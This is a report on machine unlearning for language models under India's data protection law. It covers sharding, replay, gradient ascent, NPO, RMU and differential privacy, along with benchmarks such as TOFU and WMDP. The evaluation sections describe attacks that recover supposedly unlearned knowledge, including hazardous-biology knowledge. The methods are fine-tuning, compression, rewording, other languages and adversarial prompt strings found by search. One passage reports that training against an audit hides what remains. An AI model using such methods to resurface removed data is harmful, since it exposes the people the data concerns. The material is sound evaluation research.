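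Retraining a leading model would cost a large developer much more than ₹50 crore, so a fine alone would give it little reason to retrain. The Board must consider whether the company gained from the breach, but it cannot exceed the maximum fine to take that gain away. Directions are therefore likely to matter more than fines to the biggest companies, while a ₹50 crore fine could ruin a startup.

Italy blocked ChatGPT within ten days of the bug, and blocked DeepSeek about as quickly after it suddenly became popular. India's process is slower. The Board must have fined the developer at least twice and must advise the government in writing that blocking would serve the general public. The government then hears the developer and decides. A single grave breach is not enough, so in an emergency the Board would have to issue an interim order and rely on the developer to obey it. If a foreign developer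 ignored the order, as DeepSeek might have done, the Board would have to complete two penalty cases before it could advise blocking.

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation, including for distress, from a company that harmed them by breaching the regulation. The Indian Act has no equivalent, so if an assistant disclosed someone's address and they had to move, a fine on the developer would not cover their costs.

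She might still sue in a civil court. Section 39 bars civil courts from hearing matters the Board is empowered to handle, but she could argue that it does not bar her claim because the Board cannot award damages. The developer would answer that the matter is the breach itself, which the Board can investigate. If the assistant had falsely called her a murderer, she could more easily sue for defamation, because that claim does not depend on the Act.

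## How machine unlearning works

If a model's weights hold personal data about Meera, deleting her chats from the corpus and logs does not remove that data from the weights. Machine unlearning is the branch of computer science that tries to change the trained model so that the deleted records no longer affect it.

### What counts as unlearning

Researchers define unlearning by comparison with a model that was never trained on the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give the standard definition in *Position*. A developer has a training set D and wants to remove a "forget set" F, which leaves a retained set R. The ideal result is the model the developer would have got by training on R alone.

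Training involves chance, because the software starts from random weights and shuffles the text. Two runs on identical data therefore end with different weights, and the definition has to compare probabilities instead of single models. Let Θ_R be a model trained on R, and Θ′ the model that the unlearning procedure produces. Unlearning is **exact** if, for every set S of possible models,

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] = \Pr[\Theta_R \in S]$$

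S could be, for instance, all the models that give Meera's address when someone types her name. **Approximate** unlearning allows a margin:

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[\Theta_R \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta' \in S] + \delta$$

As in differential privacy, ε limits the change in odds and δ allows for rare failures, but here the unlearned model is compared with a retrained one. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning. Yoon and colleagues accept other measures of closeness, including some that compare the models' answers, as long as the benchmark is still a model retrained without F.

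Under this definition, unlearning a record may not remove the facts in it. If the newspaper article and the stranger's forum post both give Meera's street, the model will still contain the street name after the developer perfectly unlearns the post, because a model retrained without the post would still learn it from the article.

A model can decline to answer a question without having unlearned the data behind it. Yoon and colleagues complain that many papers report success when a model stops giving the expected answer, without checking what a retrained model would do. Their example is a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems. A developer could stop it from answering those problems while it kept the general skill it had gained from the solutions. By the definition, it would have unlearned the solutions only if a model retrained without them had the same skill.

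Nobody can confirm exact unlearning by inspecting a model's weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) points out that different training sets can produce the same weights, and that training twice on the same set can produce different ones. The evidence therefore has to be the procedure the developer followed.

### Retraining from the beginning

The simplest exact method is to delete the records from the corpus and train the model again. This meets the definition automatically, but it takes as much computation as the original training. Training Meta's Llama 2 70B took about 1.7 million hours of processor time, according to Lizzo and Heck (2024) in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*. A cluster of 1,000 such processors would need about ten weeks.

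A developer cannot subtract one record's contribution from a trained model, because each adjustment to the weights during training depends on all the earlier ones. A forum post used on the third day slightly alters every later step. Bourtoule and colleagues found no efficient way to measure one record's effect on the final weights of a large network.

### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated (SISA) training, which reduces the computation needed for retraining by limiting how far each record's influence can spread.

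1. **Sharding.** The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and puts each record in only one.
2. **Isolation.** It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models never exchange updates.
3. **Slicing.** It divides each shard into slices and adds them to the training one at a time, saving a copy of the weights (a checkpoint) before each addition.
4. **Aggregation.** When a question arrives, every model answers it, and the software combines the answers by voting or by averaging their probabilities.

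To delete a record, the developer finds its shard and slice, loads the checkpoint from just before that slice, and retrains that shard's model from there without the record. The other models were not trained on the record, so they need no change.

With 20 shards, a deletion request that affects one shard requires retraining a twentieth of the system. Slicing reduces this to about a thirtieth on average, because training can restart partway through the shard.

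The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If K requests land at random among S shards, each shard has a chance of (1 − 1/S)^K of escaping them all, so the expected number of shards to retrain is

$$S\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right)$$

| Requests in the batch | Shards touched, out of 20 | Share of the system to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
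| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

A batch of 50 requests would require retraining 20 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), or about 18.5, of the 20 shards on average. Handling them one at a time would mean retraining 50 shards, equivalent to two and a half complete trainings. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once a batch contains about three times as many requests as there are shards.

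In their experiments, they used 20 shards of 50 slices each to delete eight records from a dataset of shopping histories 4.63 times faster than by full retraining. Deleting 39 records from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was only 1.36 times faster.

The arithmetic is based on one record per request, but one person can appear in many records. If ten commercial directories copied Meera's entry as a company director, and the developer chose to remove all ten copies, her request alone would affect about eight of the 20 shards. Any copy the developer missed would leave its influence in another shard.

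The developer can avoid this for chats by using account numbers to put each user's conversations in the same shard. It can't do so for web text, because one page often names several people, and each of them may appear on other pages with still more people. Grouping everything that mentions the same person would put most of the corpus in one shard. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies such links between records as a reason it is hard even to decide what to remove.

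Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest putting the people most likely to request deletion into a few small shards, but warn that this could be unfair. People whom a system treats badly may be more likely to withdraw their data, and isolating their records could make the system's predictions about them worse.

Each model in a sharded system learns from only a fraction of the data, which reduces accuracy. On simple tasks, such as recognising house numbers in photographs, using 20 shards lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, the share of pictures for which the right label was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. With a language model, the developer would also have to run all 20 models to produce each token.

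Sharding works better when the models share a common starting point. The researchers adapted a network already trained on ImageNet to a smaller set of pictures, using ten shards. Accuracy fell by about four points when only the network's top guess counted, and by less than one point when any of its top five guesses did. By analogy, a developer could pretrain one language model and shard only the fine-tuning on users' chats. It could then delete Meera's chats exactly, but the newspaper article would remain in the shared pretrained model.

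*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) notes that sharding and checkpointing are impractical to add once a developer has trained and deployed its model, so the developer has to plan for them before training. If it trained a single unsharded model on Meera's records in 2026, it cannot shard that model afterwards.

### Replaying a recorded training run

A newer exact method, described in *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025), keeps a single model. For each small training batch, it logs the records it contains, the random seed, the size of the training step and the batch's place in the schedule. It also saves checkpoints during training.

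After a deletion request, the software copies the training data without the deleted records. It returns to the last checkpoint before any of them appeared and repeats the rest of the run on the recorded schedule. Wherever a deleted record would have come up, it inserts a dummy text with zero weight, which contributes nothing to training.

Abdullah X compared each replay with a separate run that had treated the deleted records in the same way. Each pair matched bit for bit, including the internal state of the training program. The three models had about 160 million, 1.5 billion and 2.8 billion weights. The test on the largest model removed a random 5% of 20,256 records, and all 2,775,208,960 weights were identical.

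These experiments used one processor at a time and continued training existing models instead of replaying pretraining from the start. A large developer trains on thousands of processors, and the exact timing and order of their arithmetic would also have to be reproducible.

The guarantee concerns one particular training run, in which the deleted records leave gaps in their batches. When Abdullah X closed the gaps by repacking the remaining records into new batches, as ordinary retraining would, the weights differed even though the data was the same. Both procedures are valid ways of training without the deleted data, so a developer that promises exact deletion needs to specify which one it means.

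The log takes little space. For the 2.8-billion-weight model it came to about 4 megabytes, against 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint. The main cost is the replay, which depends on how early the deleted records appeared. If m records lie at random positions in a single pass through the data, the expected share of the run to repeat is about

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

Deleting one record means replaying half the training run on average, and deleting 20 means replaying 95% of it. In the 5% test, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. Replay saves much more time when the records come late in training, so a developer could make deletion faster by training on users' chats last.

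After replay, the developer would still have to erase the old checkpoints saved after the deleted record first appeared, because they carry its influence. The log also keeps the identifiers of deleted records, which could be personal data if they contain a username. Abdullah X suggests replacing them with protected pseudonyms.

### Editing a model that already exists

Most work on language models uses approximate methods, which edit the trained weights without repeating the training. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe the usual recipe as fine-tuning with two goals:

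$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_f L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda_r L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The forget loss falls as the model moves away from the unwanted data, and the retain loss falls as it keeps its other abilities. The two λ values set the balance between these losses. This takes far less compute than retraining because the developer processes only the forget set and a sample of other text.

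Unlike retraining or replay, these methods usually need the unwanted text or something close to it. A developer that wanted to unlearn a user's chats this way would have to do so before erasing its last copy of them.

Approximate unlearning methods offer no proof that the result resembles a retrained model. They provide only empirical evidence of forgetting, according to *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026). *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* reports that researchers have mostly tried these methods on models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which is small compared with leading commercial models.

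### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training raises the probability of each training text. Gradient ascent does the reverse for the forget set, by minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to the text y after the prompt x. If the model completes Meera's name with her address, each step makes that completion a little less likely. The method can change any of the weights. It does not reverse the original training steps, because it starts from the final weights rather than the weights the model had when it was first trained on the address.

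The log-probability of the unwanted text has no lower limit, so the objective always rewards reducing it further. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2024) explains that the updates do not weaken once the model has stopped producing that text. The weights keep changing, and the model soon loses its general abilities and produces gibberish, which the paper calls catastrophic collapse.

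A developer can stop unlearning early or add a retain loss, which penalises the model for getting worse on other text. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning methods, reports that the outcome still depends heavily on the settings. Knowing when to stop is also difficult, because the developer has no retrained model to compare with.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to prevent the collapse. It adapts a method that developers use to teach models which of two answers people prefer, but keeps only the rejected answers. Its objective is

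$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The reference probability π_ref comes from the model before unlearning, and β controls how quickly the push fades. Unlike the objective for gradient ascent, this one cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it shows that each update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by

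$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start, the two probabilities are equal, so w is 1. With β set to 1, w drops to about 0.18 when the model gives the text a tenth of its original probability, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. Records that the model no longer reproduces therefore cause little further change to it. As β approaches zero, w stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

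Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. It still moves towards collapse, so developers normally add a retain loss to NPO too.

NPO shares another weakness with gradient ascent. Both make a text less likely than before, but under the definition its probability should match what a retrained model would give. A model that had never seen the stranger's post would probably treat Meera's real address like any other address in Pune. If the edited model gives it a much lower probability than nearby addresses, someone with the weights could notice the gap and work out which address the developer had tried to remove. The edited model may also still produce the address when someone words the question differently, and the developer would miss this if it checked only the original wording.

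### Steering internal representations

As a network reads text, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Steering methods change these activations for unwanted material. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced one to remove knowledge that could help people carry out biological or cyber attacks. It minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\left\|M_\theta(x)-\left(M_0(x)+c\,h\right)\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\left\|M_\theta(x)-M_0(x)\right\|^2$$

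M_θ(x) is the edited model's activations at one chosen layer, and M₀(x) is the original model's. The first term pushes the activations for unwanted text in a direction h, by an amount that c controls. The second term keeps the activations for other text close to the original model's, and α sets the weight of this term.

The original version found the direction h by comparing the model's activations for two prompts, one describing a novice in the subject and the other an expert. A later version, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes activations towards a random direction instead. The developer updates only three neighbouring layers, which reduces computation enough to make the method practical for a model with 34 billion weights.

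When a prompt mentions the subject, the edited model's later layers receive distorted input and its answers become unreliable. The layers before the edit are unchanged, so any information they hold about the subject remains.

The distortion can also spread to related subjects. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes this to RMU's perturbations, which do not distinguish unwanted knowledge from useful knowledge that shares its activations. If a developer used steering on text about Meera, the model might become unreliable about other people with her name or other directors of her company.

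When a model unlearns one private person, the retain set may not protect what it knows about the people around her. *The WMDP Benchmark* found that unlearning by steering worked better when the retained text was clearly different from the unwanted text, because similar text could teach the model the same knowledge again. Text about the people around her is the most similar to text about her.

Lizzo and Heck train small matrices to represent one skill, then subtract them from the weights of Llama 2 70B. When they removed school-level word problems this way, the model's score on plain arithmetic fell from 99% to 63%. An extra step that protects what the two skills share kept arithmetic at 96%. Like steering, this method removes an ability rather than the influence of particular records, so it does not aim to match a retrained model.

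### Methods that come with a proof

Certified methods fall between these edits and full retraining, and aim to prove that the edited model meets the (ε, δ) definition. They usually add random noise to the weights to hide any remaining trace of the deleted record.

Most of the proofs don't apply to neural networks because they require the loss to be convex, meaning that it has a single lowest point, which training always reaches. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues describe a newer proof that covers neural networks, for a method that fine-tunes the model on the retained data with noise. However, the model's quality can fall noticeably as the number of weights grows, so the method is poorly suited to models with billions of them.

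Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues propose protecting the data before training. The developer trains a base model on an anonymised version of the data, then fine-tunes it on the originals to recover quality. After a deletion request, the developer returns to the base model and repeats only the fine-tuning, without the deleted records. Those records can then affect the new model only through their anonymised version.

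This is a sensible design, and the paper reports a better balance of quality, computation and forgetting than other methods with guarantees. However, the tests used four datasets of tables and images. Anonymising a table means altering known columns such as age and postcode, whereas a web page can identify Meera in any sentence.

### Filters and instructions

An output filter can block any reply that contains Meera's address, but it leaves the weights as they are. A developer can also instruct the model in the prompt not to discuss her, or have software check each question against a store of forbidden material and add a confidentiality instruction when it finds a match.

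Ren and colleagues classify these methods as suppression. They are quick and easy to reverse, and they don't damage the model's other abilities. But they only work while the developer controls the service, because someone who downloads the weights receives neither the filter nor the instruction.

Filters can also require the developer to keep the information it wants to hide. A filter that blocks Meera's address needs some record of it, though the developer could store a scrambled version and compare that with each answer.

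Like unlearning, training a model to reply "I don't know" changes its weights, but Yoon and colleagues classify it as refusal because it changes how the model responds to certain questions without removing the influence of the data behind the answers.

An assistant may also draw on information from outside the model. Xu and colleagues describe how the same fact can survive in search indexes, caches, long-term memory and the records of software agents. If the developer unlearned Meera's chats from the weights but left a summary of them in the assistant's memory feature, the model would read the summary and repeat it. Unlearning also has to last, because later fine-tuning on an overlooked copy of the data could teach the model the same fact again.

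### Differentially private training

Differential privacy, which the DEPA handbook uses for hospital and bank data, limits every record's influence in advance through a cap and added noise. Both enter the calculation at each training step:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \sigma C z\right)$$

Here g_i is the adjustment computed from example i, C is the cap on its size, B is the number of examples in the batch, z is random noise and σ sets how much noise to add.

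In 2025 Google released a language model with 1 billion weights that it had pretrained entirely with differential privacy, on the same 13 trillion tokens as an earlier model. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google used batches of about 518,000 examples to limit the effect of the added noise. The researchers tested roughly a million training passages with 50-token prompts and detected no memorisation, while earlier Gemma models all showed some.

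| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights, without differential privacy | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

According to the paper, the model performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The proportional loss is largest in general knowledge, as one would expect, because limiting each example's influence makes it hard to learn facts that appear only a few times.

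The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. With ε at 2, one sequence can change the odds of any outcome by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from the δ allowance. For a group of sequences, the standard calculation multiplies ε by their number, so two sequences about Meera raise the limit to about 55. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, which would raise it to about 1.2 million. People whose details appear on many pages are the least protected, as they are under sharding.

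Differential privacy limits a record's influence on a model but, unlike exact unlearning, does not remove it entirely. Bourtoule and colleagues note that only an ε of zero would do that, and a model trained that way could learn nothing from its data. Xu and colleagues add that differential privacy does not carry out later deletion requests. Under the approximate definition of unlearning, however, a developer might not need to do anything when asked to delete one sequence, because its model is already close to one trained without that sequence. This argument becomes less convincing with each further request, as the deleted sequences form a larger group.

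A developer could also apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning on users' chats. This would limit what the model learns from Meera's conversations, and the developer could set the limit per user instead of per sequence. It would not remove anything the model had already memorised in pretraining, as *VaultGemma* points out.

Fine-tuning this way also reduces quality. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that at an ε of 3, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights fell from 90% to 75% at sorting news articles by topic, and from 80% to 46% at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing among the three possible answers on the second test would score about 33%. Relaxing ε to 8 recovered only about two points on each test.

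## How unlearning performs when tested

Approximate unlearning comes with no proof that it worked, so a developer that edits its model's weights has to measure the result. The edited model should no longer hold the unwanted data, but it should keep its other knowledge, including facts about closely related people. The data should also stay gone when someone trains the model further, compresses it or rewords a question.

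By definition, the standard for judging unlearning is a model trained without the data. Building one is practical only on a small scale, so most benchmarks use small models and made-up facts.

### Benchmarks built on invented people

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), released in 2024, is one of the most widely used unlearning benchmarks. According to *UnlearningSoup* (2026), it contains 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictional authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They also fine-tune a second copy, the reference model, on only the authors they want to keep. Because the authors are fictional, the reference model was never trained on the deleted ones, even in pretraining.

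For each question about a deleted author, researchers compare the probability the model gives to wrong answers with the probability it gives to a reworded correct answer. This yields a "truth ratio" per question. They then compare the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the reference model, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$D=\max_x\left|F_u(x)-F_r(x)\right|$$

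F_u(x) is the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is x or lower, and F_r(x) is the same share for the reference model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test turns D into a p-value, which TOFU calls forget quality. A model passes if this value is above 0.1, which means the test found no clear difference between the two models. A separate score, model utility, combines nine measures of what the model can still do.

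MUSE, another benchmark, uses news articles and books. Abdullah X lists its six criteria as verbatim memorisation, memorisation of knowledge, privacy leakage, retained utility, scale and sequential deletion. Privacy leakage means that an outsider can tell whether a text was in the training data.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, combined TOFU, MUSE and the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge in one software suite, and released more than 450 models for others to study. They compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, trying 27 settings for each. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so one very low component makes it low even if the others are high.

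| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Remaining ability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU, which steers activations | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

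The retrained model scores 0.31 for forgetting, presumably because a model that knows nothing about an author still assigns some probability to the right answer. A score above 0.31 is therefore no better. Gradient ascent with a retain loss scores 0.97 for forgetting but almost zero on privacy, because its answers about the deleted authors differ so much from those of a model that never saw them.

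SimNPO scores within 0.05 of the retrained model overall but falls 0.37 short on privacy. Xu and colleagues point out that leaving privacy out of the combined score reverses the ranking in favour of gradient ascent with a retain loss.

Newer methods are better at suppressing deleted answers. *BLADE* (2026) reports that on a model with 3 billion weights, two methods, BLADE and PDU, consistently cut the probability of the deleted answers to 0.01 or less at all three deletion sizes while preserving the model's abilities. Under the definition, however, that probability should match a retrained model's, which may well be higher.

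Results have been less encouraging on benchmarks with more personal content. *LUME* (2025), which includes invented biographies with personal identifiers, found that the methods of the time could not remove sensitive information without significantly damaging the model.

### Whether removed facts come back

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model that had been made to unlearn hazardous biology with a method called RMU. Unlearning had cut its accuracy on the WMDP benchmark's multiple-choice questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After further training on five examples of material it was supposed to keep, accuracy rose to 62.4%.

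In August 2026, Song, Liu and colleagues published a much larger audit, *Measure, Don't Optimize*, which examined 398 publicly released models that had unlearned TOFU authors by one of eight methods. They searched the models' middle layers for signs of a deleted author's name on questions where the model no longer produced it. They scored these signs on a scale where 0 is the level in a retrained model and 1 is the level before unlearning.

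Of the 398 models, 85% showed more of this hidden access than the retrained model, and the median score was 0.69. NPO did best, with a median of 0.00. Models trained to answer "I don't know" had a median of 1.00, so by this measure the training had removed nothing.

Song and colleagues then briefly trained some of these models on some of the deleted authors and asked about others. One model, which gradient ascent with a retain loss had changed only superficially, recovered 80% of the missing answers. With different settings, the same method allowed only 2.5% to recover. For RMU, the two figures were 69.5% and zero. Knowing which method was used is therefore not enough to predict how durable the unlearning will be, and a developer would have to test the particular model it had edited.

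Compression can also undo unlearning. People who run a downloaded model on modest hardware often store each weight in fewer bits, which rounds it to one of a small set of values (16 for 4 bits). If unlearning moved a weight from 0.431 to 0.427, both may round to the same value, and the edit disappears. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that 4-bit compression generally left more of the unwanted material in the model than 8-bit compression did. *TULIP* (2026) proposes a method that remained effective at 8 bits but became less so at 4.

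Rewording a question is even easier because it requires no access to the weights. Dorna and colleagues cite earlier work in which paraphrased questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. In *TULIP*'s tests, the forget quality of NPO and SimNPO dropped sharply on TOFU's reworded questions. This is likely because these methods lower the probability of particular answers to particular questions, and the effect does not fully extend to other wordings.

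### The argument that the tests prove little

Feng and colleagues, who include researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the UK AI Security Institute, argue that much of this evidence is hard to interpret because flawed tests can make unlearning look better or worse than it is.

When a model answers correctly after further training, the knowledge may have survived unlearning, or the model may have learned it from the further training. To see whether the second explanation was possible, researchers fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's authors. Its accuracy on questions about other authors improved significantly. It could not have remembered those authors, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess. Some of the recovery in earlier TOFU experiments may have come from the same patterns.

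Prompts can also carry information about the answers. In an earlier experiment, researchers used an automated search to find a 100-token string that restored about 55% accuracy on roughly 1,300 hazardous-biology questions. A string of that length can hold about 1,500 bits, enough to encode the answers to 55% of the questions, which take about 1,430 bits. Feng and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice by tuning a string on a model deliberately overfitted to the test. Placing that string before the questions raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

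The bit count shows only that a string could contain the answers. The experiment is better evidence, although some of the gain might come from the string helping a small model handle the multiple-choice format. High accuracy after such a search does not prove that the knowledge survived in the weights.

Test results also depend on the form of the answer. With a string found by search added to the prompt, one unlearned model scored 53.9% when researchers checked which answer letter it gave the highest probability, but 26.3% when they read what it wrote. A third kind of test, which looks for short prompts that make the model output a given text, ranked RMU and NPO differently depending on the form of the answer.

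Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and disclose how much information a test feeds into the model, and that they test several answer formats. They are right that earlier results cannot be accepted without further scrutiny, but their experiments used few methods and only academic benchmarks, and do not show that unlearning works. The drop to 26.3% might mean that the model had lost the knowledge, or that it could no longer express it in that form.

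### Tests with better controls

The most direct way to answer the first objection is to give the retrained model the same further training as the unlearned one. Anything the retrained model learns must be new, so only the unlearned model's additional gain counts as recovery. Song and colleagues measured recovery this way and found that models with more hidden access still tended to recover more (a correlation of 0.35 across all the models they attacked) and in fewer steps.

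Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, copy activations from the unlearned model into the original model, one layer at a time, and measure how much worse the original becomes at giving the deleted answer. If the copied activations still carry the fact, the original can still answer. The method requires no further training or search for prompts. Its score runs from 0, for knowledge left intact, to 1, for removal as complete as in the retrained model.

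Models with 1 billion weights that were trained without 10%, 50% or 100% of the deleted material scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00, close to the true proportions. The score also almost perfectly separated 30 models that had the knowledge from 30 that lacked it, at 0.971 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A common measure of overlap between the model's answer and the correct text reached 0.722.

Lee and colleagues also corrected an error in earlier stress tests. Compressing a model sometimes makes it write badly, which lowers its score for reproducing deleted text and looks like better forgetting. Their version penalises both rises and falls in that score.

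These tests become less reliable when a developer trains a model to pass them. Song and colleagues added their audit to the unlearning objective. The hidden-access score improved from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that recovered after further training rose from 28% to 39%. The training had made the remaining knowledge harder for the audit to detect. A regulator that announced a single test in advance would give developers a reason to train models to pass it, perhaps without intending to.

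Both tests also need a reference model retrained without the deleted records. Retraining is a day's work for a small model and 200 invented authors, but a developer that could retrain its main model this way would not need unlearning.

### Removing a real person

An erasure request under the Act would concern a real person, whose data, if scraped, would have entered the model during pretraining. TOFU's invented facts enter through fine-tuning as question-and-answer pairs, and the researchers know every sentence that contains them. Lizzo and Heck (2026) caution in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* that findings on such facts may not hold for real personal information embedded during pretraining.

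Some benchmarks come closer. Xu and colleagues list RWKU, which targets real entities, and WPU, which uses Wikipedia biographies and checks whether the model starts inventing things about the person or loses related facts. In another, DUSK, some facts in the deleted text also appear in text the model should keep. This resembles Meera's case if both the newspaper and the stranger's forum post name her street.

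However, RWKU's subjects are famous, as is almost anyone with a Wikipedia biography. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) presents WikiMem, a dataset for measuring what a model holds about an individual, so that a developer knows what to remove on request. WikiMem draws on Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia, and the paper leaves people outside Wikidata to future work.

No published study appears to have removed information about an ordinary private person from a pretrained model and checked the result. Famous subjects may be harder to unlearn, because facts about them have left more traces, but they are easier to test, because researchers can confirm beforehand that the model has learned those facts. If a model never learned Meera's address, its failure to produce it after unlearning is no evidence that unlearning worked.

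### Many requests, one after another

TOFU's largest deletion covers 20 authors in a single batch. A developer with millions of users would receive deletion requests every day, and each edit would start from weights that earlier edits had changed. In 2025, Ren and colleagues listed sequential requests among the practical gaps in unlearning.

According to Xu and colleagues, later edits can restore what earlier ones removed and gradually weaken the model's other abilities. They recommend retesting earlier targets after each change. If a developer handled 1,000 requests one at a time and tested everyone covered so far after each edit, it would run 500,500 tests. Batches of 100 would reduce this to 5,500, but people would wait longer for erasure.

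The MUSE benchmark includes sequential deletion, and a newer one, PCH, tests how successive requests interact. O³, a method designed for such requests, gives each one a small add-on to the weights and uses a detector to control when it is active. In tests on three tasks and seven datasets, it preserved more of the model's ability than competing methods did. But it is closer to a filter than to removal, because the original weights don't change, and anyone who obtained them without the detector and add-ons would have the model as it was before unlearning. No one appears to have published a test with thousands of separate requests from individual people on a model of commercial size.

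### From English to Indian languages

A developer that unlearns a fact in English needs to know whether the model will still reveal it in Hindi. Lizzo and Heck tested this with a translated version of TOFU in an earlier study, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). Bilingual reviewers checked 400 examples in each language and accepted 96.5% of those in Hindi. The researchers removed 10% of the authors in English, using a method of their own that subtracts a learned matrix from the weights, and then asked about them in other languages. These are the results for Llama 3, a Meta model with 8 billion weights:

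| Language of the questions | Forget quality (above 0.1 passes) | Loss of remaining ability |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 3% |
| Italian | 0.249 | 15% |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 14% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 | 22% |
| Hindi in Devanagari script | 0.040 | 31% |

Llama 3 passed when the researchers typed Hindi in Latin letters, as many Indians do on their phones, but failed when they used Devanagari, the standard script. Aya 23, a multilingual model of the same size, did nearly the same. Most of the unlearning did carry over to Devanagari, since Llama 3's forget quality there was below 10⁻¹⁶ beforehand. The last column, calculated from the published utility scores, shows that a deletion made in English removed ten times as much of the model's ability in Hindi as in English, which is at least as worrying for Indian users as the failure in Devanagari.

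Deletion in Hindi carried over poorly to English, where the same questions scored 0.0017, a clear failure. If Meera complained in Hindi about a Hindi post and the developer removed only the Hindi version, anyone could still get the information by asking in English.

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) ran a far wider test in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, covering 174 combinations of language and script. They taught models invented facts in one of 27 languages, removed the facts in that language, and then asked about them in the others. In the language used for removal, all three unlearning methods removed at least 97% of what the model had gained from the training.

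| Method | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 30% | 49% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 71% | 26% |
| RMU | 18% | 75% |

Script mattered here too. After one deletion with questions in romanised Hindi, the probability of the right answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in Devanagari, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

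Results for Bengali look better, but *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) attributes much of the strong forgetting to broad damage to the model's knowledge, which would make facts appear deleted in any language. It reports that with gradient ascent and a retain loss, deletion in English left a score of only 0.009 for access to the same facts in Bengali, while deletion in Bengali left 0.519 in English.

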